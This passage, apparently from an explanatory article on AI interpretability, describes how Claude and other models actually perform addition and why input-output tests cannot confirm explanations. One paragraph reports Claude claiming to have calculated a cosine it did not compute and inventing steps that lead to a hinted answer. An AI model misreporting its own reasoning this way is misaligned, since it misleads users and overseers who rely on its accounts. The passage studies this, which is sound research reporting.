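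Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from the many human explanations in its training text, but developed its own way of adding in training, since nobody showed it how to add without writing out the steps. Other models also add in unusual ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them with what the researchers call the "Clock" algorithm. The basic idea resembles turning a dial numbered from 0 to 9, where moving 6 steps from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5.

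The school method wrongly describes what happened inside Claude, but it predicts Claude's answers very well. Someone who believed Claude used it would predict 95 for this sum, and would also be right about every other sum that Claude gets right. Similarly, the three loan programs make the same decisions by different steps. Tests that compare only inputs and outputs can't tell such processes apart, so even an NSG of 100% wouldn't show that an explanation describes the process the model used.

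The difference matters when the model gets an answer wrong. If the rough estimate were 87 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be off by ten. An engineer who trusted the explanation would look for a mistake in carrying the 1, which isn't one of the steps the researchers found.

When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but Anthropic's researchers found no sign of any such calculation. When they included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted number.

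Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it showed might come from the method rather than the model. A person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.
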